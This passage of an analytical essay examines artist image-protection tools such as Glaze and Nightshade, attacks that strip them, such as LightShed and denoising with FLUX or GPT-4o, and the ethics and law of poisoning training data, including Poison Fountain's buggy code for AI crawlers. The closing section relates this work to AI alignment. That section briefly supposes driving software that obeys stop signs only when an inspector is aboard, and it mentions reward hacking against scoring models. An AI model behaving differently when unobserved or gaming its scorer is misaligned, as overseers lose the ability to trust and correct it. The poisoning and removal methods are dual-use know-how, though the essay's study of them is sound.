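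The harm therefore comes mainly from mistaken beliefs about the tool, which the Glaze Project's website could encourage. The site plainly states that Glaze is not permanent and that future methods may expose pictures protected today. But it also lists steps that do not break Glaze, including adding noise, resampling and smoothing, and says that an attack will have difficulty unless it "knows exactly the dimension Glaze operates on", although noisy upscaling does not require this knowledge. Each listed step may fail on its own, but an artist who reads the list could easily conclude that no simple combination would work either.

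### How LightShed reconstructs the alteration

Noisy upscaling replaces much of a picture, whether or not the picture is protected. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to recognise a protective alteration and estimate what it looks like, so that they could remove it and leave the rest of the picture alone.

The method works as follows:

1. The attacker runs a public protection tool on ordinary pictures and collects each picture in both its original and altered forms.
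2. The attacker trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and builds an output from the compressed version. Its task here is to extract the alteration from the altered picture.
3. When the attacker finds a protected picture online, the network estimates its alteration, and a program subtracts this estimate from the picture.

The estimate does not have to be perfect. Suppose the protection raises a pixel from 0.50 to 0.53 and the network estimates a rise of 0.025. Subtracting the estimate gives 0.505, which leaves a sixth of the alteration. In the earlier 10,000-pixel example, a perturbation of 0.03 per pixel lowered the classifier's score by 3. A sixth of that perturbation would lower it by only 0.5, from 2 to 1.5, and the classifier would still give the right answer.

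This approach contradicts the Glaze Project's argument that Glaze is hard to undo partly because its changes differ from one artwork to the next. Foerster agreed that the changes look different but told Fast Company Middle East that "it's still the same process that is applied". A network can learn the regularities this process leaves behind. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, citing the LightShed work, likewise describes Glaze's alterations as structured patterns that recur across images.

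LightShed flagged 99.98% of pictures altered with Nightshade and no unaltered ones. Foerster and colleagues also report that it worked against Glaze and other popular tools, and that a single model could recognise alterations from different tools. The 99.98% rate applies only to Nightshade, so LightShed may detect pictures protected with Glaze at a different rate.

The LightShed researchers say they want to help artists. In TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025), they write that the existing tools offer "only a false sense of protection". Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists need to know they are still at risk, and that she hopes to work with others on better tools. On the project's website, her co-author Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi describes the attack as a chance to "co-evolve defenses". The team gives its code only to people who request it for research.

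The Chicago lab's main pages show no specific response to LightShed. The Glaze Project's list of known attacks includes IMPRESS and noisy upscaling but not LightShed. The version 2.2 notice on Glaze's home page mentions support for newer graphics cards but no new defence.

### Dropping a picture or cleaning it

A company that can detect altered pictures can leave them out of its training data, or remove the alterations and train on the pictures. The Nightshade team pointed out that leaving them out gives some artists what they want, but an artist has no protection if the company succeeds in removing the alterations.

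Detection alone is enough to defeat Nightshade's attack on the model. In the Chicago experiments, about 100 altered pictures reliably corrupted one concept in a small update. An ordinary caption filter caught 47% of them, so an artists' campaign would need about 190 to get 100 past it. If LightShed caught 99.98%, the campaign would need 500,000. That number could be lower if LightShed did worse on pictures that differ from its test set, or if the Chicago lab changed Nightshade so that an older detector missed it.

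A company with hundreds of millions of pictures has little reason to clean the altered ones. It loses almost nothing by dropping a few thousand, and dropping them avoids the risk that some of the alteration remains. Someone who wants to copy a particular artist can't drop her pictures, because only they teach the model her style, and so has more reason to clean them. Detection may therefore keep some protected art out of large models, but it doesn't stop the fine-tuning that Glaze was meant to prevent.

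A large company could also clean every picture. If each picture took one second, cleaning 600 million would take one graphics card 19 years, but 1,000 cards could finish in a week. A detector would reduce the work by picking out the pictures that need cleaning.

A company can also leave the pictures alone and change the model. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) describes a version of Stable Diffusion's feature extractor that reacts much less to small alterations. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 10,000 pictures, varying the share altered by Nightshade, and the attack's success rate stayed low. With the new extractor, the model also accurately rebuilt pictures protected with Glaze and Mist. Rebuilding a picture is easier than learning an artist's style from it, so this is only indirect evidence against Glaze. But the method would leave the artist's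 pixels untouched, so the Chicago lab's main objection to noisy upscaling would not apply to it.

### Asking an image generator to remove the noise

Pleimling and colleagues showed in 2026 that an imitator may no longer need a special method to remove the protection. They gave ordinary image generators protected pictures and a short instruction such as "Denoise the image", but no information about the protection. They tested this on six protection schemes, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and four open models, including FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.

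The schemes did not include Glaze or Nightshade. Three were watermarks, and another, SIREN, hides a mark that should reappear in the output of any model trained on the picture. Cleaning the training pictures with FLUX cut the share of resulting images that researchers could trace from 100% to 1.6%. UnGANable protects photos of faces from manipulation. An attacker could recognisably reconstruct none of its protected faces at first, but 78% with Stable Diffusion 3. An ordinary blur reached 63%, so this protection was weak against much older methods too.

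The test closest to Glaze used 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist. The researchers fine-tuned an older version of Stable Diffusion on them and used the image model CLIP to classify the style of the resulting imitations. They compared FLUX with INSIGHT, a specialised attack that cleans a protected picture using a photo of it as a guide.

| Training pictures | Van Gogh was CLIP's first guess | Van Gogh was among its first three |
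|---|---|---|
| Protected with Mist | 0% | 1.3% |
| Cleaned with INSIGHT | 0.7% | 48.2% |
| Cleaned with FLUX | 4.1% | 74.6% |

FLUX clearly restored much of what Mist had blocked, and did better than the specialised attack. However, CLIP still rarely ranked Van Gogh first, so the figures do not show that the imitations were as good as ones based on unprotected paintings. Van Gogh is also an easy case for an imitator, because the model had learned his style before it was fine-tuned.

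A second test compared FLUX and GPT-4o with LightShed and noisy upscaling on Mist-protected photos of cats. Participants judged which of two generated pictures was the better cat. When judging how well the picture fitted the concept, they preferred GPT-4o's results to those of either LightShed or noisy upscaling in at least 87% of pairs. They also preferred pictures based on unprotected photos to those based on LightShed's output in over 85% of pairs. Pleimling and colleagues conclude that LightShed fails to remove Mist.

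The results support this conclusion less firmly than the percentages suggest. Participants showed no significant preference between pictures based on unprotected photos and pictures based on photos that still had Mist's protection, so Mist may have had little effect in this test, and LightShed's own processing may have damaged the pictures. With 15 participants and about 20 pairs for each type of picture, the first study could detect only large differences. Producing a good picture of a cat is also a different task from convincingly imitating an artist. More than 80% of GPT-4o's results looked better than those based on unprotected photos, which suggests that it improves pictures as it cleans them. Such improvements could replace an artist's brushwork with the generator's own.

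The study also bears on the dispute over disclosure. Foerster and colleagues restrict access to their code, and the Chicago lab keeps its own code secret. Both precautions make an attack somewhat harder for a casual imitator, but they matter little if anyone can upload a picture and ask a commercial chatbot to remove the noise. Pleimling and colleagues informed the designers of the affected tools and published their own code.

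### Building alterations that survive

The obvious defence is to design the alteration to survive removal. Pleimling and colleagues tried this for UnGANable by running an image generator after every step of the search for an alteration, so that the next step could compensate for what the generator removed. The attack still succeeded on 83% of the 17 pictures they tested. The search stopped making progress after four steps, probably because the generator removed most of what each step added. The same approach failed completely for SIREN.

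They see more promise in alterations that vary slowly across a picture, because image generators tend to replace fine speckle but preserve broad variations. A watermark called VINE uses such alterations, and it was still detectable in 88% of pictures after FLUX had processed them. But much of VINE's signal was at the edges, so cropping away 0.7% of the picture reduced detection to 7%. Unlike a watermark, a style cloak would also have to change the features that a model learns, so VINE's resistance may not carry over to tools like Glaze.

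Newer tools have reportedly outperformed Glaze under milder processing. *StyleProtect* (2025) compared six tools after JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to make files smaller. It measured how closely the imitations matched the original style, so lower scores mean better protection. *StyleProtect* scored 0.26, Glaze 0.40 and Mist 0.20. The paper also tested a blur, but the stated strength of 0.05 would leave a picture practically unchanged if the unit is pixels. Compression is a much weaker test than an image generator. Mist had the best score here, but FLUX still removed much of its effect from the Van Gogh paintings.

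### The case for using the tools anyway

To use any of these attacks, someone who fine-tunes a model on whatever pictures they find still has to realise that the pictures are protected, pick a method and check the result. This extra work is most likely to deter casual imitators, particularly when they can use another artist's unprotected work instead. In ABC News' 2024 article *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work*, experts said that protective tools make imitation harder but don't prevent it, and that they would become less effective as AI improved.

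This advantage shrinks for popular artists, because one determined imitator can clean the pictures, fine-tune a model and share it with everyone else on a marketplace such as CivitAI. A less famous illustrator may never attract an imitator that determined.

The same tool at the same strength also protects some artworks much better than others. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that these differences are larger than random variation between fine-tuning runs can explain. Its method, PATINA, makes one short trial alteration to predict how well various tools and strengths would protect a particular work. It then chooses the weakest alteration that should reach the level the artist wants, or warns the artist if none is likely to. Such a warning would address part of the false-security objection, because artists could keep their most vulnerable pictures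 offline, but it could not predict how well the other pictures would withstand future removal tools.

The alternatives that Hönig and colleagues call for are mostly outside an artist's control. The LightShed team notes that copyright protects a specific work, not a style. OpenAI added safeguards in 2025 to block some requests for the style of a living artist, but they don't bind other companies or people who run open models at home. An artist can stop posting, at the risk of losing clients who find her online, or post small, watermarked copies, as many already do. Running Glaze takes a few minutes and is a reasonable precaution for work she intends to post anyway, but it is not a good reason to post work she would otherwise keep private.

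## Is poisoning scraped training data legitimate self-defence?

Glaze raises few ethical difficulties because, when it works, it worsens images only for people who fine-tuned a model on one artist's work. Nightshade can also change the images a model generates for people who have never heard of the artist, so it is harder to justify.

### The artist's case

The case for Nightshade starts from ownership. An artist alters her own picture and posts it, without breaking into a company's computers or sending the company anything. The picture does not harm people who look at it, link to it or print it. It does harm only if a company copies it and trains on it, and a company that asks her first can get a clean copy.

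This is a good argument, but it relies on too simple a view of consent. Some artists have agreed to training without noticing. For *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) read the terms of the eight services that host most artists' websites. They found that Wix can train its own AI tools on customers' content to maintain and improve its services. An artist who posts Nightshade pictures on a Wix site could therefore damage a model she has allowed to train on them. Copying without consent can also be lawful. Singapore's copyright law has an exception for computational data analysis, and Japan's has a similar one.

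Self-defence also has to be necessary. If a request is enough to keep crawlers away, an artist has less reason to damage a model. The Nightshade team maintains that requests do not work. It calls opt-out lists "unverifiable and unenforceable" and says that companies have disregarded them (quoted in Boing Boing's *Nightshade, a new tool artists can use to poison AI models*, 2024).

### Do crawlers obey when artists say no?

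Zhao and Shan helped test this claim in the study by Liu and colleagues, presented at the 2025 Internet Measurement Conference (IMC). Their co-authors at UC San Diego included Stefan Savage, who had led the car-hacking work there. The study deals mainly with robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner states which crawlers (programs that download pages automatically) may visit which pages, though crawlers can ignore it.

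The team set up two websites whose robots.txt files barred AI crawlers, then logged visits from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited without prompting. Seven complied with the files, including those OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta use to collect training data. ByteDance's crawler fetched the file but downloaded the pages anyway. The ninth, which fetches pages for ChatGPT's users, visited once without fetching the file, though it complied in a separate test. The team also tested 23 crawlers that other companies run for apps in ChatGPT's store, and only one fetched the file and complied with it.

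The largest companies' own crawlers thus behaved better than the Nightshade team's statement suggests. However, the test could not identify a crawler disguised as an ordinary browser, and a company that obeys the file today may still hold pictures it copied years ago.

The study found a bigger obstacle on the artists' side. Of the 203 artists surveyed, 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Most of the 1,182 artists' websites examined used one of eight hosting services, and only one of these, the paid version of Wix, let customers edit the file. None of the Wix customers in the sample had done so. Squarespace offers a switch that tells AI crawlers to stay out, but only 17% of its customers in the sample used it.

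A site can also block AI crawlers, for example through the network company Cloudflare. Blocking is stronger than a request, but a site that blocks Google's or Apple's crawler risks disappearing from that company's search results. Neither method protects a copy that someone else posts on social media.

Opt-outs therefore fail many artists, but more often because the artists cannot use them, or don't know how, than because the biggest companies ignore them. An artist whose host gives her no control can more credibly say she has run out of options than one who has left the Squarespace switch off. The findings also suggest that hosts could help without harming anybody by turning the protection on for everyone, as Carbonmade already does against two crawlers.

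### Can poisoning make licensing the cheaper choice?

Zhao's team says its goal is to make unlicensed training so expensive that paying artists becomes a real alternative, "not to break models". Silicon Republic's *AI beware* quotes the team's description of Nightshade as putting "a small incremental price" on each piece of data taken without authorisation. Zhao told Scientific American that the extra cost could in theory lead companies to pay for rights instead of cleaning scraped pictures.

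The direct cost of cleaning scraped pictures is probably far too low to make licensing the cheaper option. If cleaning a picture takes one second on a graphics card that rents for $2 an hour, a company can clean 600 million pictures for about $333,000. Licensing them at only 10 cents each would cost $60 million, 180 times as much. A detector such as LightShed would make cleaning even cheaper.

The risk of a failed training run may matter more, since a company cannot be sure that its filter catches everything. Zhao concedes in Axios' *"Poison pill" could sabotage AI trained with unlicensed images* (2023) that a company can go back to an older model, but says poisoning makes it harder to build new ones. If the pressure on companies comes from this risk, Nightshade has to threaten real damage to a model, which makes the statement that its goal is not to break models somewhat less convincing.

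Some evidence suggests that owners who can withhold their material get paid. Liu and colleagues found that 484 popular websites stopped excluding OpenAI's training crawler between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers that had announced licensing deals with OpenAI, such as Condé Nast. But these publishers have large collections and can negotiate over all their material at once. A single illustrator has neither advantage, and she would still have no one to negotiate with if she used Nightshade.

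### Users, researchers and people who rely on captions

The main objection is that poisoning also harms people who scraped nothing. Someone who asks an image generator for a dog and gets a cat can see the mistake at once and loses little more than time and perhaps the price of the picture. Errors in text or code are harder to notice. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage" from campaigns against chatbots and image generators. The warning is much more convincing for chatbots, because people act on what they read there.

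Developers and the people who poison images share the blame if a poisoned model puts its users at risk. Zhao told Axios that developers "are responsible for what their models produce". A company that trains on strangers' pictures without checking them does bear much of the responsibility, as a restaurant would if it served mushrooms it had picked without identifying them. But someone who planted poisonous mushrooms where she expected the restaurant to pick them would also be to blame. Nightshade's users likewise intend the model to make errors, even if they would prefer that nobody took their pictures.

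Nightshade also has the same effect on a model whatever the purpose of the training. University researchers use many of the same public datasets as companies, and captioned pictures also help to train software that describes images to blind people. A large company can restore an earlier model and pay for another training run, while a university group may have had the money for only one. Poisoning could therefore do the most harm to people who have little to do with the commercial use that artists object to.

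In the Chicago experiments, captioning software still described an altered photo of a dog as a dog, which is somewhat reassuring for accessibility. But the software had not been trained on Nightshade images, so the result does not show how such training would affect its captions.

A more selective method is Kudurru, a program by the start-up Spawning that detects attempts to harvest large numbers of images from a website. The owner can then block the visitor or send it the wrong pictures. More than a thousand websites were participating, according to an AFP report published by TRT World. Kudurru responds to what a visitor does, whereas a Nightshade alteration stays in every copy of the picture, including one that a researcher later receives in a dataset. Kudurru may still mistake a researcher's program for a company's. Sending wrong pictures can also affect the users of a model trained on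 them, which blocking the visitor avoids.

### Misuse, and who calls whom abusive

Someone could use Nightshade's method to make a model draw a politician as a criminal, or to sabotage a competitor's product. Zhao acknowledges this risk in MIT Technology Review's *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI*, but says an attacker would need thousands of altered pictures to seriously damage the larger models.

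That reply is hard to reconcile with the case for the tool. If damaging a large commercial model takes thousands of pictures, scattered artists will struggle to threaten one too. If about a hundred pictures can corrupt one concept in an update, as the team's experiments indicate, a malicious group could easily produce them. The 250-document backdoors also showed that larger models do not always need more poisoned data to corrupt. Artists may still gain more than attackers, because even without a free app, attackers could have developed a similar method from published poisoning research. The release made the method easier to use, but it also gave companies early notice of a weakness in their training.

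AI companies have said little in public about the tools. An OpenAI spokesperson did not comment directly on data poisoning but said the company was working to make its systems "more robust against this type of abuse", according to 80 Level's *OpenAI describes artists' use of Glaze, Nightshade as abuse*. The quotation names neither tool, so it does not fully support the headline. Zhao told AFP that his team was protecting people against "invasive and abusive AI models".

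The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, maintains an incident database with an entry called *Artists Use Data Poisoning to Sabotage AI Image Generators* (2023). The entry's summary is AI-generated, and it carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. Labels such as "sabotage" don't help to decide whether the practice is justified, because each side considers the other's conduct the original abuse.

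### Trespass, booby traps and salt in the sugar bowl

Comparisons with physical property are common in this dispute, but most are inexact. Poisoning would be like defending land if scraping were like trespass, but the artist has put her picture where anyone may look at it, and the crawler leaves her copy untouched. She loses control over how others use the picture, and perhaps loses future work. The comparison is closer when a robots.txt file forbids crawling, because the crawler's operator has then ignored the equivalent of a "no entry" sign.

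Critics could compare Nightshade to a booby trap. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Supreme Court of Iowa held a couple liable after a shotgun they had rigged in an empty farmhouse wounded a trespasser. The court reasoned that owners may not use force likely to kill or seriously injure someone just to protect property. That reasoning does not apply to Nightshade, which injures nobody physically. But a trap also harms whoever sets it off, whether a burglar or a firefighter, and Nightshade can likewise damage the model of anyone who trains on the poisoned images.

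A closer comparison is the dye pack that banks hide among banknotes to stain them after a robbery. It spoils the stolen money and hurts almost no one but the robber. Glaze is quite similar, since it spoils imitations made from the artist's pictures. Nightshade fits the comparison less well, because it can also spoil the images that the AI developer's customers ask for.

Tanner, Vered and Cadman (*In the face of rampant AI, is ‘data poisoning’ a new form*, 2026) prefer sabotage by workers as the precedent. Their article, which Stuff republished, mentions hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls and farm workers who broke machinery. An artist has a better claim than either group because she alters her own property, not her employer's. But the hotel's guests had to drink the salted coffee, so the example also illustrates the objection that poisoning can harm innocent users.

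Self-defence normally means stopping an attack on oneself. One artist's few Nightshade pictures will hardly affect a model that learns from millions, and they do not stop the model from learning her style, which is what Glaze is meant to do. If Nightshade works, it is because many people use it and companies fear the combined effect, which makes it collective deterrence more than self-defence. Deterrence can be legitimate too, but it needs a stronger justification when the threatened harm falls partly on others.

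### The argument from civil disobedience

Tanner and colleagues, all at Monash University in Australia, accept that poisoning may be illegal but argue that it may be ethical civil disobedience if governments let AI companies violate people's rights to privacy, copyright or safe work. They compare poisoning with Rosa Parks's refusal to move to the back of a bus. They also cite the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that civil disobedience, though illegal, helps stabilise a constitutional system.

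Rawls's account of civil disobedience does not fit Nightshade well. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he defined it as a public, nonviolent and conscientious act against the law that aims to change laws or policies. Those who commit it appeal openly to the majority's sense of justice and accept the legal consequences. Parks kept her seat publicly, but a Nightshade picture works only if the company does not notice the alteration, and the artist usually remains anonymous among thousands of others.

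The lab has been much more open than most saboteurs, since it published the method and warned four companies in advance. Artists could also state on their websites that their pictures contain poison. A company that read the notice could leave the pictures alone, which is what the artists want. But the notice would also help a company find the pictures and clean them.

The argument also depends on whether posting an altered picture is legal. If so, posting one is ordinary protest rather than disobedience, and needs less justification. Tanner and colleagues acknowledge that because people trust AI systems too much, poisoned answers could add to the harms being protested.

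In the Polish article *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) doubts that poisoning amounts to resistance at all. He recounts how Google's AI Overviews described a cat that wears a top hat and speaks Cantonese. He writes that such methods demonstrate the limits of AI systems fairly easily, but are hard to regard as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made content online. This criticism is strongest against pranks, which don't change the relation between artists and companies. Nightshade at least is meant to support a specific demand, that companies pay for the pictures or leave them alone.

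### Poison Fountain wants something else

Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, makes no such demand. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a statement on the project's website that machine intelligence threatens the human species and that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The project gives website owners links to hide in their pages, which lead crawlers to what it calls a practically endless stream of poisoned data. A member told The Register that the data is computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The claim that the project's members work for major US AI companies rests on this person's word.

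A company can avoid Nightshade's effects by licensing pictures from their creators. Poison Fountain has nothing to license, because its files have no use except as poison. Nobody loses anything when a crawler copies them, so the argument from ownership does not apply. Defending the project requires the much larger claim that AI is dangerous enough to justify damaging it, regardless of who built it or how they got their data.

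Even people who accept that claim have reason to doubt the method. A model that learns from faulty code may write faulty code for a hospital or a bank, where the error might go unnoticed for months. Such a model would be less reliable but not necessarily less powerful. The campaign might also lead companies only to filter their data better. Landymore notes that it is not yet clear how many websites will take part or whether companies can easily filter out the material.

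A website owner could use the same technique more defensibly by putting the links in a part of the site that robots.txt closes to all crawlers. Only crawlers that ignored the file would then collect the poison, which would restore the condition that makes the artists' case persuasive. Users of a model trained on the poison would still be at risk.

### Does an anti-hacking law cover a picture?

In the United States, the law most likely to apply is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) examines whether the Act covers attacks that mislead a model without breaking into a computer.

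One of their hypothetical cases closely resembles Nightshade. A financial start-up asks internet users to submit examples of behaviour and rate how risky they are, to train a model that scores creditworthiness. Teenagers submit thousands of skateboarding pictures and rate them as cautious. One teenager, whose social media page is full of skateboarding, gets a loan and doesn't repay it. Calo and colleagues find the case ambiguous because the teenagers planted a false connection in the model but used the system as the start-up had set it up.

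The relevant part of the CFAA applies to anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation. Practically every computer connected to the internet counts as protected. Most cases also require at least $5,000 in damage or a threat to health or safety. Applied to an artist who uses Nightshade, each part of this test leaves room for dispute:

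- **Transmission.** A picture file is information, and courts have interpreted the word broadly. In one case it covered a radio signal that jammed a police dispatch system. But the artist sends the file to her own web host, and the company's crawler fetches it from there.
- **Damage.** One appeals court found damage where a flood of calls and emails reduced a company's ability to use its systems and data. A model that draws cats for dogs might qualify, but the company would have to connect the loss to a particular artist's pictures.
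- **Intent.** The artist wants the picture to spoil a model if someone trains on it, but may hope that nobody does. The team's statement that it does not aim to break models helps her a little. Poison Fountain's announcement that it wants to inflict damage would help a prosecutor.
- **Authorisation.** Nobody authorised the artist to change the model, but she bypassed no security and the company chose to take the file. In *United States v. Kane*, a man won money from a poker machine by pressing buttons in an order that triggered a software fault. The court did not apply the CFAA, because he had not circumvented any protection.

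HubSpot's *Poisoning your enemies is generally frowned upon* suggests that a company would probably compare Nightshade to knowingly sharing a computer virus. The comparison is weak, because a virus runs on the victim's computer, while an altered picture has no effect until the company decides to train on it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed another part of the CFAA, which covers people who misuse access they already have. The Court showed some reluctance to stretch the law, but it did not interpret the wording on transmission and damage.

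Calo and colleagues worry that if courts treat altering a stop sign to mislead a car as hacking, wearing make-up to mislead a face recogniser might count too, although they expect most people to see the make-up as a reasonable way to protect privacy. They note that courts read the law more broadly when public safety is at stake. Someone who poisoned data for a medical system would therefore run a greater legal risk than an artist who poisoned pictures of dogs. They recommend clearer limits on prosecutors, an exemption for research, and pressure on companies to build systems that are harder to trick.

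British law is in some ways broader. Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised acts in relation to a computer by someone who intends to impair a program or the reliability of data, or is reckless about doing so. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a former employee sent his old company about five million emails. The High Court held that the owner of an email address agrees to receive messages, but not ones sent to disrupt the system. A company that scrapes pictures could argue that it agreed to collect pictures, but not poisoned ones. The artist would answer that the company took the picture itself, whereas the emails in *Lennon* were sent to the recipient.

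Tanner and colleagues also think that interfering with a model would probably breach AI companies' terms of service. That may be true for a customer who feeds false data to a chatbot, but an artist who has never used the company's service has not accepted its terms.

### Is scraping a wrong in the first place?

The word "self-defence" assumes that someone has done the artist a wrong. Whether scraping breaks copyright law depends on the country and on how the company obtained and used the works. In the United States, companies rely on fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. The courts reached different results in 2025:

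| Case | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Summaries of legal rulings | Not fair use, for a legal search tool that competed with the owner |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Books | Training was fair use, but building a permanent library of pirated copies was not |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Books | Fair use, because the authors offered too little evidence of harm to their market |

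In *Bartz*, the case in which Zhao served as an expert, Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims about pirated books. The judge in *Kadrey* stressed that his ruling did not make Meta's conduct lawful in general. He thought training without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals. Illustrators make the same complaint. But none of the three rulings concerned an image generator trained on pictures from public web pages.

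European rulings were also mixed. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. The High Court then held that Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy, because it did not store Getty's pictures. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics that its models had memorised.

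The European Union's copyright directive of 2019 gives artists a clearer right to refuse. Companies may copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right to do so. For works online, the reservation should be machine-readable. The AI Act of 2024 confirms that developers of general-purpose models need the owner's permission to mine reserved works. Liu and colleagues add that a draft code of practice under the Act required signatories to respect robots.txt.

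A company that trains on a picture despite a valid reservation of rights therefore violates the artist's legal rights as well as her own sense of what is fair. But she has to make the reservation first, and many hosting services don't let her edit the file that crawlers read, so the right is most useful to artists who control their own websites.

The AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in medical devices or hiring, to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent and detect manipulation of their training data. This requirement neither permits poisoning nor makes it an offence for artists.

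Even if the courts eventually decide that all training on public pictures is lawful, artists will not have to make their pictures useful for it, just as a homeowner may draw the curtains although passers-by may lawfully look in. This argument is enough to defend Glaze, but it only partly defends Nightshade, which is meant to damage models trained on the pictures. The defence of Nightshade depends more on whether the company ignored a refusal, and it is strongest when the artist has clearly stated one.

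### Has anyone gone to court over it?

No company is publicly known to have sued an artist for using Nightshade or a participant in Poison Fountain, and no prosecutor is known to have charged one. HubSpot's article also found no direct legal precedent. This does not show that poisoning is legal, because a company has other reasons not to sue. It would have to prove that a particular person's files entered its training data and caused a measurable loss, and the artist's lawyers could demand records of what else it had scraped. It might also have suffered no loss, since nobody has publicly confirmed that Nightshade damaged a commercial model.

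## How these security groups stand to AI safety and alignment

Researchers use the word "safety" for protection against different adversaries. Identifying the adversary therefore helps in comparing these security groups with researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

The Michigan and Washington researchers studied the danger that a stranger could put stickers on a stop sign so that a self-driving car drives through it. The Chicago group opposes conduct such as the maker using the car's pictures of pedestrians to train a face recogniser without asking them. Much alignment research deals with failures that happen without any tampering, as when the maker trains the driving software to keep trips short and the software learns to stop at signs only when an inspector is on board.

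| | Stickers on a sign | Pictures used without consent | Software with the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | A stranger | The company that builds the model | The AI system itself |
| Who is at risk | People on the road | People in the pictures | Anyone the system affects, including its maker |
| What would help | A model that still reads the sign correctly | A model that cannot learn from the pictures | A system that behaves the same when nobody is checking |

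The software counts as an adversary if training rewarded behaviour its makers did not want, even if it is not malicious. A better defence against stickers on road signs would not correct that behaviour, because a car can read every sign perfectly and still have learned to ignore some of them.

### How the groups describe and fund their work

In the road-sign paper, safety means fewer crashes. Eykholt and colleagues chose road signs partly because they matter for "transportation safety" and partly because their simple appearance makes changes hard to hide.

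The team thanks the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for five grants. Its other supporters include Berkeley Deep Drive, a research centre for machine learning in cars, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, the Hewlett and MacArthur foundations, and the Tech Policy Lab at Washington. None of these supporters works mainly on alignment, and the team presented the paper at a computer vision conference. The funding and venue show which research communities the project belonged to, but not what its members thought of alignment.

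Kohno writes on his website that he tries to imagine the world in 5, 10 or 15 years, "anticipate what risks and harms might arise" and study them in advance. Many alignment researchers could describe their work that way. In 2022 and 2023 he also sat on the AI safety steering committee of the Partnership on AI, a group of companies, universities and charities. But much of his recent work on AI deals with harm people do to each other, such as making fake nude pictures of someone or using an AI agent to spy on a partner.

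The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab now groups safety with security and privacy in its research on AI agents, which are systems that take actions for a user. Its page *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems* presents this research as a continuation of the lab's long work on emerging technologies. The NSF and Microsoft help fund the research, and the lab publishes it at security conferences, at workshops of the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS, and at a conference on AI, ethics and society.

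Zhao describes a different purpose for his lab, which is to protect "those most vulnerable to harms produced by generative AI, both intentional and not", in the abstract for a talk on 30 September 2026 that appears in IEEE's *Protecting Human Creators from Generative AI*. He argues that computer scientists should be accountable for how others use their results, and says his research agenda is driven by the people it affects. His biography lists faculty awards from Google, Amazon and Facebook, so he has at times had the industry's support. He has also served on the steering committee of a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

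On the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains (2024), Zhao said that "the hype around intelligence is really overblown" and that language models were reaching a plateau in their ability to give correct information. Models have improved a great deal since then, but his case for protecting artists does not depend on that forecast, because an illustrator can lose work to a model that copies her style whether or not the model is intelligent. Zhao also said that he had given talks at AI companies and that many employees there agreed with him about protecting human creators.

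The word "alignment" does appear in these groups' papers, but only for matching a sticker to a tilted sign or captions to pictures.

### The case for counting robustness as AI safety

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, made the broadest case for including this kind of work. They defined safety research as work that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with emphasis on long-term and rare but severe risks. They divided it into four problems:

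- **Robustness** means building models that withstand attackers and unusual events.
- **Monitoring** means detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour, including backdoors.
- **Alignment** means building models that represent and safely pursue human values that are hard to specify.
- **Systemic safety** means using machine learning to reduce wider risks, such as cyberattacks.

Under this scheme, the sticker and LiDAR attacks clearly belong to safety research but not to alignment research. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the example of a car that has to recognise a tilted or partly hidden stop sign but ignore one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. They also urged researchers to look beyond tiny pixel changes and study attacks that people can see, as the road-sign team had already done.

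In 2016 Amodei and colleagues published a narrower list of safety problems, illustrated by accidents that a household cleaning robot might cause. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that their list concentrated on alignment and robustness, while the 2021 scheme added monitoring and systemic effects. By robustness, the 2016 list meant coping with conditions that differ from those in training, not with deliberate attacks such as stickers on a road sign. Whether the road-sign attack counts as safety research therefore depends partly on whether the definition covers deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

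The two fields also share a technical problem, because training a model can turn up adversarial examples even without a human attacker. Developers often use one model to score another model's answers during training. Suppose the scoring model wrongly gives top marks to one bad answer in a thousand. If the model in training produces ten bad answers, the chance that at least one gets top marks is about 1%. If it produces 10,000, the chance is more than 99.99%. Training then reinforces the bad answers that got top marks, which are adversarial examples against the scoring model.

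*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) connects adversarial examples to Goodhart's law, the general problem that a measure stops being useful once someone optimises for it. This connection is probably the best argument that robustness matters for alignment. It supports research on robust scoring models more directly than research on road signs, though the mathematics is similar.

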